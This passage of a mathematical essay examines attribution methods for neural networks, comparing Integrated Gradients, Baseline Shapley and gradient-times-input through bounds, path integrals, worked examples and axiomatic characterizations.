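The true gap between $(\tfrac12, \tfrac12)$ for Baseline Shapley and $(1,1)$ for gradient-times-input is $\sqrt{1/2}$, or about 0.71, which is much smaller than the bound. But the norm of gradient-times-input is only about 1.41, so a method that gave both features zero would also be within the bound.

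Completeness rules out that method because it requires the scores to add up to 1, but it still allows a wide range of scores. Scores that add up to 1 have the form $(\tfrac12 + t, \tfrac12 - t)$, and their squared distance from $(1,1)$ is $2t^2 + \tfrac12$. This is at most 4 when $t$ is between about $-1.32$ and $1.32$. The theorem and completeness together therefore allow anything from $(1.82, -0.82)$ to $(-0.82, 1.82)$, so they don't determine which feature matters more or whether a feature raised or lowered the output.

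Subtracting a constant from the remainder in the proof can tighten the bound without changing the remainder's scores, because a constant's scores are zero. Here the remainder $(z_1 - 1)(z_2 - 1)$ runs from 0 to 1, so subtracting $\tfrac12$ halves its largest absolute value, which halves the bound to 1. The allowed scores then run from $(1, 0)$ to $(0, 1)$, so either feature could still receive all the credit or none.

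Completeness also sets a minimum distance from gradient-times-input. If gradient-times-input misses the required total by $s$, its $d$ scores must differ from those of any complete method by amounts that add up to $s$, so the Euclidean distance between them is at least $|s|/\sqrt d$. In the product example, $d = 2$ and gradient-times-input overshoots by 1, so no complete method can be closer to it than $1/\sqrt2 \approx 0.71$. Baseline Shapley and Integrated Gradients are exactly that far away.

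No other method has a smaller $L$, and so none has a tighter bound. If feature $j$ differs between input and baseline, then some smooth function of that feature alone, such as a suitable cosine wave, equals 1 at $x_j$, equals $-1$ at $x'_j$ and stays between these values elsewhere. Completeness and dummy force feature $j$'s score for this function to be 2, although the function's largest absolute value is 1. So $L$ is at least 2 for every method that satisfies the axioms, and the theorem's bound is at least $dM$.

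The number of features therefore matters. A color image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 features, so the bound is at least $150{,}528\,M$. Whether that is small depends on $M$. The earlier step of the proof bounds the gap by $L\|R\|_\infty$, with $L \ge 2$. For a classifier whose output runs from 0 to 1, this step guarantees a gap of at most 0.1 only if the output stays within 0.05 of a single tangent over the whole cube, which contains every possible image, so the classifier must be almost linear.

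The theorem's bound depends on the whole cube, even when the input is close to the baseline. If we move the input of the product example to $(0.1, 0.1)$, gradient-times-input shrinks to $(0.01, 0.01)$ and Baseline Shapley to $(0.005, 0.005)$. The bound is still 2, because $L$, $d$ and $M$ have not changed, and it is now about 141 times the norm of gradient-times-input.

The gap can be small even when the bound is large, so the gaps on trained networks have to be measured. The theorem guarantees a small gap only if the network is nearly linear across the cube.

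### Integrated Gradients falls outside the theorem

The Lipschitz condition excludes Integrated Gradients. To see this, take the functions

$$f_n(z) = \frac1n\,\sin\!\big(n^2(z_1 - z_2)\big), \qquad n = 1, 2, 3, \dots$$

with input $(1,1)$ and baseline $(0,0)$. The output of $f_n$ is never larger than $1/n$ in absolute value, so the functions shrink to zero as $n$ grows. Their slopes do the opposite. The derivative with respect to $z_1$ is $n\cos(n^2(z_1 - z_2))$. On the straight line from baseline to input, $z_1 = z_2$, so the cosine is 1 and the slope is $n$ throughout. The slope in the other direction is $-n$. Integrated Gradients therefore gives $(n, -n)$.

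When $n = 10$, the output stays between $-0.1$ and $0.1$, yet the scores are 10 and $-10$. Completeness does not prevent this, because the scores sum to zero and the output is zero at both ends of the line. The Lipschitz condition would require $L$ to be at least $\sqrt2\,n^2$ for every $n$, so no constant $L$ works. Baseline Shapley, by contrast, uses only the outputs at the four corners of the square, and its scores for $n = 10$ are about $-0.05$ and $0.05$.

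Taimeskhanov and Garreau write in their conclusion that any method satisfying the 2017 axioms "can produce attributions similar to Gradient × Input". The word "can" is appropriately cautious, because the theorem also requires the Lipschitz condition, which is not one of those axioms. The theorem does not even cover Integrated Gradients, which *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* proposed along with the axioms. In the sine example, Integrated Gradients does equal gradient-times-input, since the slope is constant along the line, but this does not follow from the theorem. Baseline Shapley, which the theorem does cover, is about 14.2 away from gradient-times-input when $n = 10$. This is consistent with the theorem because the curvature of $f_{10}$ is 2,000, which makes the bound 4,000.

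By a classical result of Frigyes Riesz, any rule that assigns a number to every continuous function on the cube, and is linear and Lipschitz in the sense above, must be a weighted sum of the function's outputs, or an integral if the weights are spread over infinitely many points. The weights can be negative, but they cannot depend on the function. Baseline Shapley has this form. In the two-feature case, the first feature's score puts weight $\tfrac12$ on the outputs at $(1,1)$ and $(1,0)$ and weight $-\tfrac12$ on those at $(0,1)$ and $(0,0)$. Integrated Gradients fails the Lipschitz condition because it uses slopes, and a function with tiny outputs can have enormous slopes. Gradient-times-input fails for the same reason, so the theorem compares methods that use outputs with a formula outside its scope.

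*GRALIS* (2026) applies Riesz's theorem more flexibly. The analyst first chooses an attribution mechanism, which determines the marginal effects the method combines. Any method that is linear and continuous in those effects must be a weighted integral of them, and the proof does not need completeness. Continuity is therefore relative to the effects the method measures, so a gradient method can be continuous in the gradients without being continuous in the outputs.

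Integrated Gradients does satisfy a continuity condition of this kind. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn use one in which a model's Taylor approximations, polynomials of increasing degree, approach the model. The scores of the polynomials must then approach the scores of the model. In this setting the derivatives converge as well as the outputs, which is what fails for $f_n$. The outputs of $f_n$ approach those of the zero function, but the slopes do not. According to *Distributing Synergy Functions* (2023), Integrated Gradients is the only method on analytic functions that satisfies linearity, this continuity condition and a particular rule for sharing credit within products of powers. (Analytic functions are those that equal their own Taylor series near every point.)

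There is a good argument that an attribution method should be Lipschitz in the model. Implementation invariance requires identical scores for models with identical outputs, so it seems natural to require similar scores for models with nearly identical outputs. Scores of 10 and $-10$ are also hard to defend for a function whose output stays between $-0.1$ and $0.1$. Adding this condition to the axioms, however, rules out Integrated Gradients. The argument against the condition is that the ripples are a real feature of $f_n$. The output changes quickly in response to a tiny change in one input, and an analyst worried about such sensitivity would want to know about it.

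Whether a method is Lipschitz also depends on how one measures the difference between two models. Miroshnikov, Kotsiopoulos and colleagues (2021), in *Mutual information-based group explainers with coalition structure for machine learning model explanations*, study marginal Shapley scores, which average over baselines drawn from the data instead of using a single one. They measure the size of a model by its typical output on real data. In one of their examples, two features differ in the data only by noise with a standard deviation of about $\delta$, and the model is $f(x) = (x_1 - x_2)/\sqrt\delta$. For $\delta = 0.01$, the typical output is about 0.14, but the two scores are $10x_1$ and $-10x_2$, each typically about 10 in size. As $\delta$ shrinks, the typical output goes to zero and the scores grow without limit. So even a Shapley method that uses only outputs can fail to be Lipschitz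 if the difference between models is measured only on inputs that actually occur.

Miroshnikov and colleagues prove that the scores become stable again if the measure of size also includes the artificial mixtures of features that the method feeds to the model. Conditional Shapley scores, which replace missing features with values that are plausible given the known ones, are stable even under the data-based measure. Taimeskhanov and Garreau's measure avoids the instability because it takes the largest difference anywhere in the cube, which covers every possible input. But the theorem then gives a useful guarantee only if the remainder is small on all of those inputs, including images of pure noise.

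All of these conditions concern changes to the model while the input stays fixed. Integrated Gradients can also be unstable when the input changes. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) gives the example $|z_1 - z_2|$ with baseline zero. Moving the input from just above the diagonal to just below it makes the first feature's score jump from $-1$ to $1$, however small the move.

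### A direct bound for Integrated Gradients

Integrated Gradients does not need the theorem, because one can compare it with gradient-times-input directly. Write $\Delta = x - x'$ for the change from baseline to input. The difference between the two scores of feature $j$ is

$$\Delta_j\int_0^1\left[\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_j}(x' + \alpha\Delta) - \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_j}(x)\right]d\alpha.$$

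The point $x' + \alpha\Delta$ is at a distance of $(1 - \alpha)\|\Delta\|$ from the input. The gradient there differs from the gradient at the input by at most $M$ times that distance. The average of $1 - \alpha$ over the line is $\tfrac12$, so the average gradient differs from the gradient at the input by at most $M\|\Delta\|/2$. Multiplying each entry by its own $\Delta_j$ increases the norm by at most a factor of $\max_i|\Delta_i|$. Therefore

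$$\big\|\mathrm{IG}(x, f) - \nabla f(x)\odot\Delta\big\| \le \frac{\max_i|x_i - x'_i|\cdot M\cdot\|x - x'\|}{2}.$$

This argument uses only the formula for Integrated Gradients, not the Lipschitz condition or any of the axioms. $M$ need only be the largest curvature on the line between baseline and input.

In the product example, the bound is $1 \cdot 1 \cdot \sqrt2/2 \approx 0.71$, which equals the true gap. The bound is also exact for the sine functions, where the curvature is zero all along the line, so the bound is zero and Integrated Gradients equals gradient-times-input. The table compares the theorem's bound for Baseline Shapley with the direct bound for Integrated Gradients, using a baseline of zero in each row.

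| Function and input | Norm of gradient-times-input | Gap for Baseline Shapley | Theorem 2.1 bound | Gap for Integrated Gradients | Direct bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $z_1z_2$ at $(1,1)$ | 1.41 | 0.71 | 2 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| $z_1z_2$ at $(0.1, 0.1)$ | 0.014 | 0.007 | 2 | 0.007 | 0.007 |
| $z^2$ at $1$ | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| $f_{10}$ at $(1,1)$ | 14.1 | 14.2 | 4,000 | 0 | 0 |

The direct bound can be larger than the actual gap. For $z^3$ at 1, the slope at the input is 3 and the forced score is 1, so the gap is 2, while the bound is 3.

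The direct bound also grows more slowly with the number of features. Within the unit cube it is at most $M\sqrt d/2$, while the theorem's bound is at least $dM$. For the 224-by-224 image, these are about $194\,M$ and $150{,}528\,M$, so the direct bound is at least 776 times smaller.

A similar argument works for Baseline Shapley. Switching one feature changes the output by $\Delta_j$ times an average of slopes at points in the box between baseline and input. Each of those slopes differs from the slope at the input by at most $M\|\Delta\|$, so the total gap is at most $M\|\Delta\|^2$. In the product example this bound is 2 at $(1,1)$, the same as the theorem's bound, but only 0.02 at $(0.1, 0.1)$. Both direct bounds shrink as the input approaches the baseline, since there is less change to explain.

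Even here, the gradient at the midpoint of the line is a better choice than the gradient at the input. The average distance to the other points on the line is $\|\Delta\|/4$ from the midpoint and $\|\Delta\|/2$ from the input, so the bound on the difference from Integrated Gradients is half as large for the midpoint.

### ReLU networks

Theorem 2.1 requires a twice differentiable function, but ReLU networks have corners. Taimeskhanov and Garreau extend the theorem to ReLU networks by replacing the network with a smooth approximation. The usual choice is softplus,

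$$s_\beta(z) = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\!\big(1 + e^{\beta z}\big),$$

a rounded version of the ReLU that becomes sharper as $\beta$ grows. The largest difference between the two is at $z = 0$, where softplus equals $(\log 2)/\beta$, or about $0.69/\beta$, instead of 0. One can make the approximation as close as one likes by increasing $\beta$.

But the curvature increases too, since the second derivative of softplus at zero is $\beta/4$. Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019) met the same problem in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, which studies how small changes to an image can alter its explanation. They describe the kinks of a ReLU network as points where the curvature diverges. For a softplus network whose gradient stays away from zero, they prove that the curvature of the surfaces of equal output is at most $\beta C$, where $C$ depends on the weights. This bound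 goes to infinity with $\beta$.

A different kind of smoothing would not help. At a kink, the gradient jumps by a fixed amount, and a smooth approximation must make nearly the same change over a short distance. That distance shrinks as the approximation improves, so the gradient's rate of change grows without limit for any ReLU network with a kink inside the cube. As the smooth network approaches the ReLU network, $LdM/2$ therefore goes to infinity and the theorem's bound becomes vacuous.

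The saturation example illustrates this numerically. It becomes $f(z) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - 2z)$ when rescaled to the unit interval, with baseline 0 and input 1. The forced score is still 1 and gradient-times-input is still 0. Replacing the ReLU with softplus makes $M = \beta$. There is only one feature, so $L = 2$ and the theorem's bound is also $\beta$.

| $\beta$ | Largest error from smoothing | Theorem 2.1 bound | True gap |
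|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.069 | 10 | 1.00 |
| 100 | 0.0069 | 100 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 0.0007 | 1,000 | 1.00 |

Only the curvature-based estimate fails in this limit. The scores of a Lipschitz method still converge, because the outputs do. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn prove a similar result for Integrated Gradients, whose scores on the softplus network approach its scores on the ReLU network as long as the line from baseline to input does not run along a kink.

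The earlier step in the proof survives, and it needs no smoothing at all. The lemma requires only that $f$ have a gradient at $x_0$, which a ReLU network has at almost every point. For any method that is Lipschitz on such networks,

$$\big\|\phi(x, f) - \nabla f(x)\odot(x - x')\big\| \le L\,\|R\|_\infty.$$

A ReLU network is piecewise linear, and its tangent at $x$ extends the piece containing $x$ over the whole cube. The remainder is zero on that piece but can become large beyond it. In the saturation example, the tangent at the input is the constant 1, and the remainder is $-\mathrm{ReLU}(1 - 2z)$, whose largest absolute value is 1. The bound is then 2, while the true gap and the total change in output to be attributed are both 1.

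The direct argument for Integrated Gradients can also be made without using curvature. The gap is at most $\max_i|x_i - x'_i|$ times the average distance between the gradient along the line and the gradient at the input. In the saturation example, the slope is 2 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second half and at the input, so the average distance is 1, which equals the true gap. For a ReLU network, the average distance therefore depends on how much the gradient changes between the linear pieces that the line crosses, and how much of the line lies in each piece.

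Another way to keep $M$ finite is to stop at a moderate value of $\beta$. Dombrowski and colleagues recommend calculating explanations from a smoothed copy of the network and find that a $\beta$ of around 1 works well. The theorem then gives a finite bound, but only for the copy. At $\beta = 1$, each softplus unit can differ from the ReLU it replaces by up to 0.69, and these differences can accumulate through the layers.

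One can also train the network to have low curvature. *Efficiently Training Low-Curvature Neural Networks* (2022) shows that a network's curvature depends on the curvature of its activation functions, the nonlinear functions such as ReLU that it applies between layers. Ordinary softplus with a small $\beta$ has low curvature, but it works badly in deep networks because $n$ softplus functions in a row map an input of zero to $\log(n + 1)/\beta$. For $\beta = 0.1$, this is about 6.9 after one function and 39 after fifty. The paper subtracts a constant to prevent this growth and adds a training penalty that pushes $\beta$ down. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the corrected function approaches the straight line $z/2$. A network built entirely from such functions would be linear, so gradient-times-input would be exact.

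## Which methods satisfy the axioms, and how much can they disagree?

Integrated Gradients, Baseline Shapley and infinitely many other methods satisfy all six axioms. On some models they all give the same scores. On others, including a network with a single ReLU, the choice of method can produce almost any split of the credit between two features.

### Path methods

A path is a curve $\gamma(t)$ that leads from the baseline, at $t = 0$, to the input, at $t = 1$. A path method follows the curve and adds up each feature's contribution to the change in output along the way:

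$$\phi_j(x, f) = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_j}\big(\gamma(t)\big)\,\gamma_j'(t)\,dt.$$

The straight line gives Integrated Gradients. Another path method switches feature 1 to its input value and then feature 2, so its path runs along the edges of the box between baseline and input. Only one feature changes along each edge, so that feature receives the whole change in output there. Ward, Kamkar and Budzik (2020) point out in *An exploration of the influence of path choice in game-theoretic attribution algorithms* that Baseline Shapley is the average of the attributions from all such edge paths, one for each order of switching. There are 2 of these paths for two features and about 3.6 million for ten.

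Every path method satisfies completeness, linearity, dummy and implementation invariance. The chain-rule argument that proves completeness for Integrated Gradients works along any path, and the other three axioms hold because the method uses only partial derivatives.

Completeness can fail for a path method when $f$ lacks a gradient at some points. The 2017 proof assumes only that $f$ is continuous and has a gradient almost everywhere. Lerma and Lucas (2021), in *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients*, object that Cantor's staircase meets this condition but violates completeness. It climbs from 0 to 1, but its slope is zero almost everywhere, so a path method would give a score of 0 instead of 1. They prove completeness under two conditions: the output of $f$ changes by at most a fixed multiple of the distance moved, and $f$ has a gradient at almost every point of the path. ReLU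 networks meet the first condition and fail the second only if part of the path runs along a kink.

The scores can depend heavily on the path. For the product $z_1z_2$ with baseline $(0,0)$ and input $(1,1)$, Lerma and Lucas show that feature 1 receives the area of the unit square below the path and feature 2 receives the area above it. The straight line gives $(\tfrac12, \tfrac12)$, while the curve $z_2 = z_1^2$ gives $(\tfrac13, \tfrac23)$.

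### Friedman's theorem and its correction

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* states that only path methods satisfy implementation invariance, dummy, linearity and completeness. It gives no proof of its own and relies on Eric Friedman's 2004 theorem about cost sharing, where $f$ is the cost of a joint project and each feature is one participant's demand. Besides the earlier restriction that the cost never falls when a demand rises, the theorem assumes that the cost is zero when nobody demands anything and that nobody's share is negative.

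Friedman proved that, under these conditions, the methods satisfying completeness, linearity and dummy are exactly the averages of monotone path methods. A path is monotone if no feature's value reverses direction between the baseline and the input. The weights in the average are nonnegative, sum to one, and can depend on the input but not on $f$.

The theorem doesn't carry over to networks, because their output can fall as well as rise, so features need negative scores. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* gives a counterexample. The model is $z_1z_2$, and the path goes from the baseline $(0,0)$ through $(0,1)$ and $(1,1)$ to the input $(1,0)$. The output stays at 0 on the first leg. On the second leg, $z_1$ rises from 0 to 1 while $z_2 = 1$, so feature 1 receives 1. On the last leg, $z_2$ falls from 1 to 0 while $z_1 = 1$, so feature 2 receives $-1$. Every monotone path holds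 $z_2$ at 0 and gives $(0,0)$, so no average of monotone paths can produce the scores $(1,-1)$.

The same detour violates Sensitivity(a), even though it satisfies completeness. For the model $z_1z_2 - z_1$ it gives $(0, -1)$, which attributes the fall in output to feature 2, although that feature has the same value at the baseline and the input.

Adding Sensitivity(a) to the list does not exclude every detour. The same paper considers paths that circle the unit square $n$ times before following the straight line to $(1,1)$. For $z_1z_2$, they give

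$$\big(\tfrac12 + n,\ \tfrac12 - n\big),$$

where negative $n$ means circling the other way. If we always make the loops follow the edges of the box between baseline and input, they satisfy Sensitivity(a). When only one feature differs from its baseline value, the box shrinks to a line segment, and that feature receives the whole change.

The paper repairs the theorem by adding an axiom called non-decreasing positivity. Under this axiom, if moving any feature from its baseline value toward its input value never lowers the output, wherever the other features are in the box, then no feature may receive a negative score. The methods that satisfy this axiom together with completeness, linearity and dummy are exactly the averages of monotone path methods.

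The proof shows why the original claim was nearly complete. A continuously differentiable model has bounded slopes on the box, so adding a steep enough linear function gives a non-decreasing sum. Friedman's theorem applies to that sum. The linear function's scores are already known, and linearity lets us subtract them to get the model's scores. The result extends to ReLU networks as long as the method is defined for them and almost none of its paths run along kinks.

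When the paper appeared, it was not known whether the original four axioms allow any methods other than averages of path methods, if paths that turn back are included. But linearity and dummy alone restrict a method considerably, because they make feature $j$'s score depend on the model only through the slope $\partial f/\partial x_j$. If two models have the same slope for feature $j$ everywhere, their difference does not depend on feature $j$. By the dummy axiom, feature $j$ scores zero for that difference, so by linearity it gets the same score in both models.

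### A disagreement on one ReLU

Suppose a workshop has $z_1$ bicycle frames and $z_2$ pairs of wheels. It can build

$$\min(z_1, z_2) = z_1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(z_1 - z_2)$$

bicycles. The right-hand side is a small ReLU network without bias terms (constants added inside the network). Take the baseline $(0,0)$ and the input $(1,3)$, so that there are one frame, three pairs of wheels and one finished bicycle.

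On the straight line from baseline to input, frames are always scarcer than wheels, so the output has slope 1 in $z_1$ and 0 in $z_2$ all the way. Integrated Gradients therefore gives $(1, 0)$. The slopes at the input are the same, so gradient-times-input also gives $(1, 0)$. Under Baseline Shapley, the first part added produces no bicycle and the second produces one, so averaging over the two orders gives $(\tfrac12, \tfrac12)$.

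*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* uses this example and calls it "somewhat subjective to prefer one result over the other". The frame is the bottleneck, since another frame would allow a second bicycle and another pair of wheels would not, but there would be no bicycle without wheels. Crediting only the bottleneck also makes the scores jump. If the number of pairs of wheels could fall from just above 1 to just below 1, Integrated Gradients would move almost all the credit from frames to wheels, while Baseline Shapley would stay close to an even split.

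The axioms do not determine a unique attribution here. Although the function is symmetric in frames and wheels, symmetry preservation does not require equal attributions for them, because their input values differ. So a method that satisfies every axiom can differ from gradient-times-input even where the gradient-times-input attributions sum to the right total.

### Mixing methods

We can build many more methods from these two. For any real number $t$, define a new method by

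$$(1 - t)\cdot\text{Integrated Gradients} + t\cdot\text{Baseline Shapley}.$$

The mixture's weights sum to one, so its scores still add up to the change in output. It also gives zero to features the model doesn't use and equal scores to interchangeable features with equal values. Linearity and implementation invariance hold because they hold for both methods. Sensitivity(a) holds because both methods give zero to any feature that equals its baseline value, so if only one feature differs from its baseline, it receives the entire change in output.

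None of this requires $t$ to lie between 0 and 1. On the bicycle model, the scores are

$$(1 - t)\,(1, 0) + t\,\big(\tfrac12, \tfrac12\big) = \Big(1 - \frac t2,\ \frac t2\Big).$$

With $t = 2$, the wheels receive all the credit. With $t = 4$, the scores are $(-1, 2)$, and with $t = -2$ they are $(2, -1)$. The distance from gradient-times-input is $|t|/\sqrt2$, so the six axioms alone set no upper limit on it.

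The same construction works for any two methods that satisfy the axioms, unless either method gives nonzero scores to unchanged features. Mixing them can then break Sensitivity(a), because their scores for the changed feature might cancel.

Mixtures with negative weights correspond to paths that double back, because traveling a path backward reverses the sign of every contribution. For example, if $A$ and $B$ are two path methods, going out along $A$'s path, back along $B$'s and out again along $A$'s gives the scores $2A - B$.

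The Lipschitz condition from the previous section excludes these particular mixtures, since Integrated Gradients fails it, but other mixtures satisfy it and have the same spread. A two-step version of Baseline Shapley goes from the baseline to the midpoint of the straight line, then from the midpoint to the input, and adds the two sets of scores. It satisfies all six axioms. On the bicycle model, the first step gives $(\tfrac14, \tfrac14)$ and the second gives $(\tfrac12, 0)$, which add up to $(\tfrac34, \tfrac14)$. With $k$ equal steps, the result is $(1 - \tfrac1{2k}, \tfrac1{2k})$, which approaches Integrated Gradients as $k$ grows. The one-step and two-step versions are both Lipschitz in the model, so all their mixtures are too, and these mixtures produce every pair of scores that sums to 1. The constant $L$ grows with the size of the mixing weights, but Taimeskhanov and Garreau set no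 limit on $L$.

### What non-decreasing positivity rules out

More frames or more wheels never reduce the number of bicycles, so non-decreasing positivity requires both scores to be at least zero. This limits $t$ to the range from 0 to 2. The axiom must hold for every model, however, and another model gives a tighter limit. With the same baseline and input, take

$$g(z) = u + z_1u(1 - u), \qquad u = z_2/3.$$

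This function never decreases as either feature increases within the box. Its output is 0 whenever $z_2 = 0$ and 1 whenever $z_2 = 3$, so switching feature 1 at either end changes nothing and Baseline Shapley gives $(0, 1)$. Between the ends, feature 1 has an effect, and Integrated Gradients gives $(\tfrac16, \tfrac56)$. The mixture gives feature 1 a score of $(1 - t)/6$, which is negative when $t$ is greater than 1. So $t$ must lie between 0 and 1, and mixtures of the two methods range from $(1, 0)$ to $(\tfrac12, \tfrac12)$ on the bicycle model.

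On the bicycle model, the six axioms and non-decreasing positivity together still allow either feature to receive all the credit. One rule switches features in order of how much they change, smallest first, and averages over the possible orders when there is a tie. It satisfies non-decreasing positivity because all its paths are monotone, and it satisfies the six axioms because interchangeable features with equal values always tie. It switches the frame first, which does not change the output, and then the wheels, which receive all the credit. Its scores are $(0, 1)$, while gradient-times-input gives $(1, 0)$. Switching the largest change first also gives $(1, 0)$.

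Non-decreasing positivity does, however, guarantee a bound that the six axioms could not. Suppose feature $j$ increases by $\Delta_j = x_j - x'_j$, and its slope stays between $s_{\min}$ and $s_{\max}$ throughout the box. Then

$$s_{\min}\,\Delta_j \ \le\ \phi_j(x, f)\ \le\ s_{\max}\,\Delta_j.$$

To prove the lower limit, we subtract $s_{\min}z_j$ from the model, which gives a function that never decreases as $z_j$ rises. Adding suitable multiples of the other features makes the function non-decreasing in those too, without changing feature $j$'s score. By non-decreasing positivity, that score must be at least zero, and by linearity it equals $\phi_j(x, f) - s_{\min}\Delta_j$. The upper limit follows in the same way. If $\Delta_j$ is negative, the two limits swap.

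Gradient-times-input lies within the same limits, because it multiplies $\Delta_j$ by one of the slopes in the box. The two scores therefore differ by at most $|\Delta_j|\,(s_{\max} - s_{\min})$. This extends the previous section's bound of $M\|\Delta\|^2$ on the total gap from Baseline Shapley to every method that satisfies completeness, dummy, linearity and non-decreasing positivity, including Integrated Gradients.

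In the unit cube, $\|\Delta\|^2$ is at most $d$, so this bound is never larger than the one in Theorem 2.1. Non-decreasing positivity is therefore a better assumption than Lipschitz continuity for arguing that the axioms keep a method close to gradient-times-input. It is also easier to justify, since it only rules out negative attributions to features that could never have lowered the output. The argument still guarantees a small gap only when the slopes are nearly constant throughout the box.

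### Where the disagreement comes from

For two features, one can calculate exactly how much two path methods disagree. Suppose both features increase from baseline to input, and compare two monotone paths, one of which stays above the other when $z_1$ is on the horizontal axis and $z_2$ on the vertical. At any value of $z_1$, the upper path has a larger $z_2$. The slope in $z_1$ may therefore differ between the two paths, and the difference is the integral of the mixed second derivative $\partial^2 f/\partial z_1\partial z_2$ over the vertical gap between them. Adding up these differences as $z_1$ goes from baseline to input gives

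$$\phi_1^{\text{upper}} - \phi_1^{\text{lower}} = \iint_D \frac{\partial^2 f}{\partial z_1\,\partial z_2}\,dz_1\,dz_2,$$

where $D$ is the region between the paths. This is a case of Green's theorem, which converts an integral around a closed loop into an integral over the area inside. Feature 2's scores differ by the same amount in the opposite direction, because both paths give the same total.

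The mixed derivative measures interaction, or how much one feature's effect depends on the other's value. It equals 1 everywhere for $z_1z_2$, so the attributions from two paths differ by the area between the paths, in agreement with Lerma and Lucas.

The function $z_1^2z_2$, with baseline $(0,0)$ and input $(1,1)$, has the mixed derivative $2z_1$, so the features interact more strongly on the right side of the square. The lowest path switches feature 1 first and gives it a score of 0. For any other path, feature 1's score is the integral of $2z_1$ over the area below the path.

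| Method | Integral below the path | Scores |
|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 first | $0$ | $(0, 1)$ |
| Integrated Gradients | $\int_0^1 2z_1\cdot z_1\,dz_1 = \tfrac23$ | $(\tfrac23, \tfrac13)$ |
| Feature 2 first | $\int_0^1 2z_1\,dz_1 = 1$ | $(1, 0)$ |
| Baseline Shapley | average of the two edge paths, $\tfrac12$ | $(\tfrac12, \tfrac12)$ |
| Gradient-times-input | not a path method | $(2, 1)$ |

Here the two complete methods, Integrated Gradients and Baseline Shapley, are about 0.24 apart, while gradient-times-input is 1.49 from Integrated Gradients and 1.58 from Baseline Shapley. But on the bicycle model, Integrated Gradients and gradient-times-input give the same attributions, and Baseline Shapley differs.

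The formula also shows when Integrated Gradients and Baseline Shapley agree. The straight line divides the box into two triangles. For feature 1, the Integrated Gradients score minus the Baseline Shapley score is half the difference between the integrals of the mixed derivative over the lower and upper triangles, which is $\tfrac12(\tfrac23 - \tfrac13) = \tfrac16$ in this example. If the mixed derivative is constant, the two integrals are equal and the methods agree. Ward and colleagues prove more generally that the two methods agree on any model that is a sum of one-feature functions and products of two features.

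If the mixed derivative does not change sign in the box, the two edge paths give the extreme scores, and every method that satisfies non-decreasing positivity lies between them. The width of that range for either feature is the size of

$$f(x_1, x_2) - f(x_1, x'_2) - f(x'_1, x_2) + f(x'_1, x'_2),$$

so four evaluations of the model are enough to find it. When the sign does change, paths can weave between positive and negative regions, and the range can be wider. It is still at most the integral of the absolute value of the mixed derivative, and so at most $M|\Delta_1\Delta_2|$.

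A ReLU network is linear on each of its pieces, so the mixed derivative is zero except at the kinks. Two paths can therefore disagree only because of kinks that lie between them. In the bicycle model, the only kink in the box runs from $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$, below the straight line to $(1,3)$. No kink lies between that line and the path that switches wheels first, so both give $(1, 0)$. The kink does lie between the line and the path that switches the frame first, which gives $(0, 1)$. Kinks parallel to an axis don't affect the comparison, because they involve only one feature.

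If a model's mixed derivative is zero everywhere, all paths give the same scores. Ward and colleagues derive this for up to three features from Stokes' theorem, the three-dimensional counterpart of Green's theorem. Such models are sums of one-feature functions, and completeness, dummy and linearity already fix their scores. On any other two-feature model, the two edge paths disagree at some input. So the axioms determine the scores at every input only when the features do not interact. Exact agreement with gradient-times-input also depends on the shape of each one-feature function.

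### Axioms that single out Integrated Gradients

The 2017 paper also claimed that the straight line is the only path that preserves symmetry, which Lerma and Lucas showed is false as well. Symmetry preservation restricts a path only when two features have equal baseline values and equal input values, so the path can bend in other cases. Their counterexample adds a curved term to the straight line, and this term is zero whenever the values are equal. They say that their path is always monotone, but for baseline $(0,0)$ and input $(1,3)$ their formula first moves both features below zero.

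Serial cost sharing, a rule from economics that Ward and colleagues describe, illustrates the same point without this flaw. All features advance at the same speed, and each stops when it reaches its input value. Features with equal values move together, so the rule preserves symmetry. For $z_1z_2$ at $(1,3)$, the path goes diagonally to $(1,1)$ and then straight up, which gives attributions of $(\tfrac12, \tfrac52)$, while Integrated Gradients gives $(\tfrac32, \tfrac32)$.

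Serial cost sharing has the weakness that its scores depend on units. If we measure feature 2 in units three times as large, the input becomes $(1,1)$ and the model becomes $3z_1z_2$. The path is now a straight line and the scores change to $(\tfrac32, \tfrac32)$, although the model's behavior has not changed. Affine scale invariance rules this out by requiring the scores to stay the same when we convert a feature to a different linear scale, such as from Fahrenheit to Celsius, and adjust the model to match.

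Lundstrom and Razaviyayn prove that, among methods that use one monotone path, only Integrated Gradients satisfies both this axiom and symmetry preservation. When every feature changes, one can rescale them all to run from 0 to 1. Symmetry preservation then requires the rescaled features to stay equal along the path, and undoing the rescaling gives the straight-line path that Integrated Gradients uses. The paper also gives three characterizations that do not assume a path.

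| Class of methods | Axioms that leave only Integrated Gradients | Requirement that Baseline Shapley fails |
|---|---|---|
| Single monotone paths | Affine scale invariance, symmetry preservation | Being a single path |
| All baseline methods | Linearity, completeness, non-decreasing positivity, affine scale invariance, proportionality | Proportionality |
| All baseline methods, on analytic models | Linearity, completeness, dummy, symmetric monotonicity | Symmetric monotonicity |
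| All baseline methods, on analytic models | Linearity, continuity of Taylor approximations, a rule for products of powers | The rule for products of powers |

**Proportionality** requires each feature's score to be proportional to its value when the baseline is zero and the output depends only on the sum of the features. If several people put money into a fund whose return depends only on the total, each should receive a return in proportion to their investment. For $(z_1 + z_2)^3$ at $(1,3)$, Integrated Gradients gives 16 and 48, which are in the required ratio of 1 to 3. Baseline Shapley gives 19 and 45, so it violates the axiom.

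Lundstrom and Razaviyayn admit that proportionality looks more sensible for sharing costs than for explaining models, since dollars are interchangeable in a way that age and income are not. Combined with affine scale invariance, proportionality covers any model of the form $g(w_1z_1 + \dots + w_dz_d)$, such as logistic regression, and requires scores proportional to $w_jx_j$. Wherever the slope of $g$ at the input is nonzero, gradient-times-input gives scores in the same proportions, so anyone who accepts both axioms must accept its ranking on such models.

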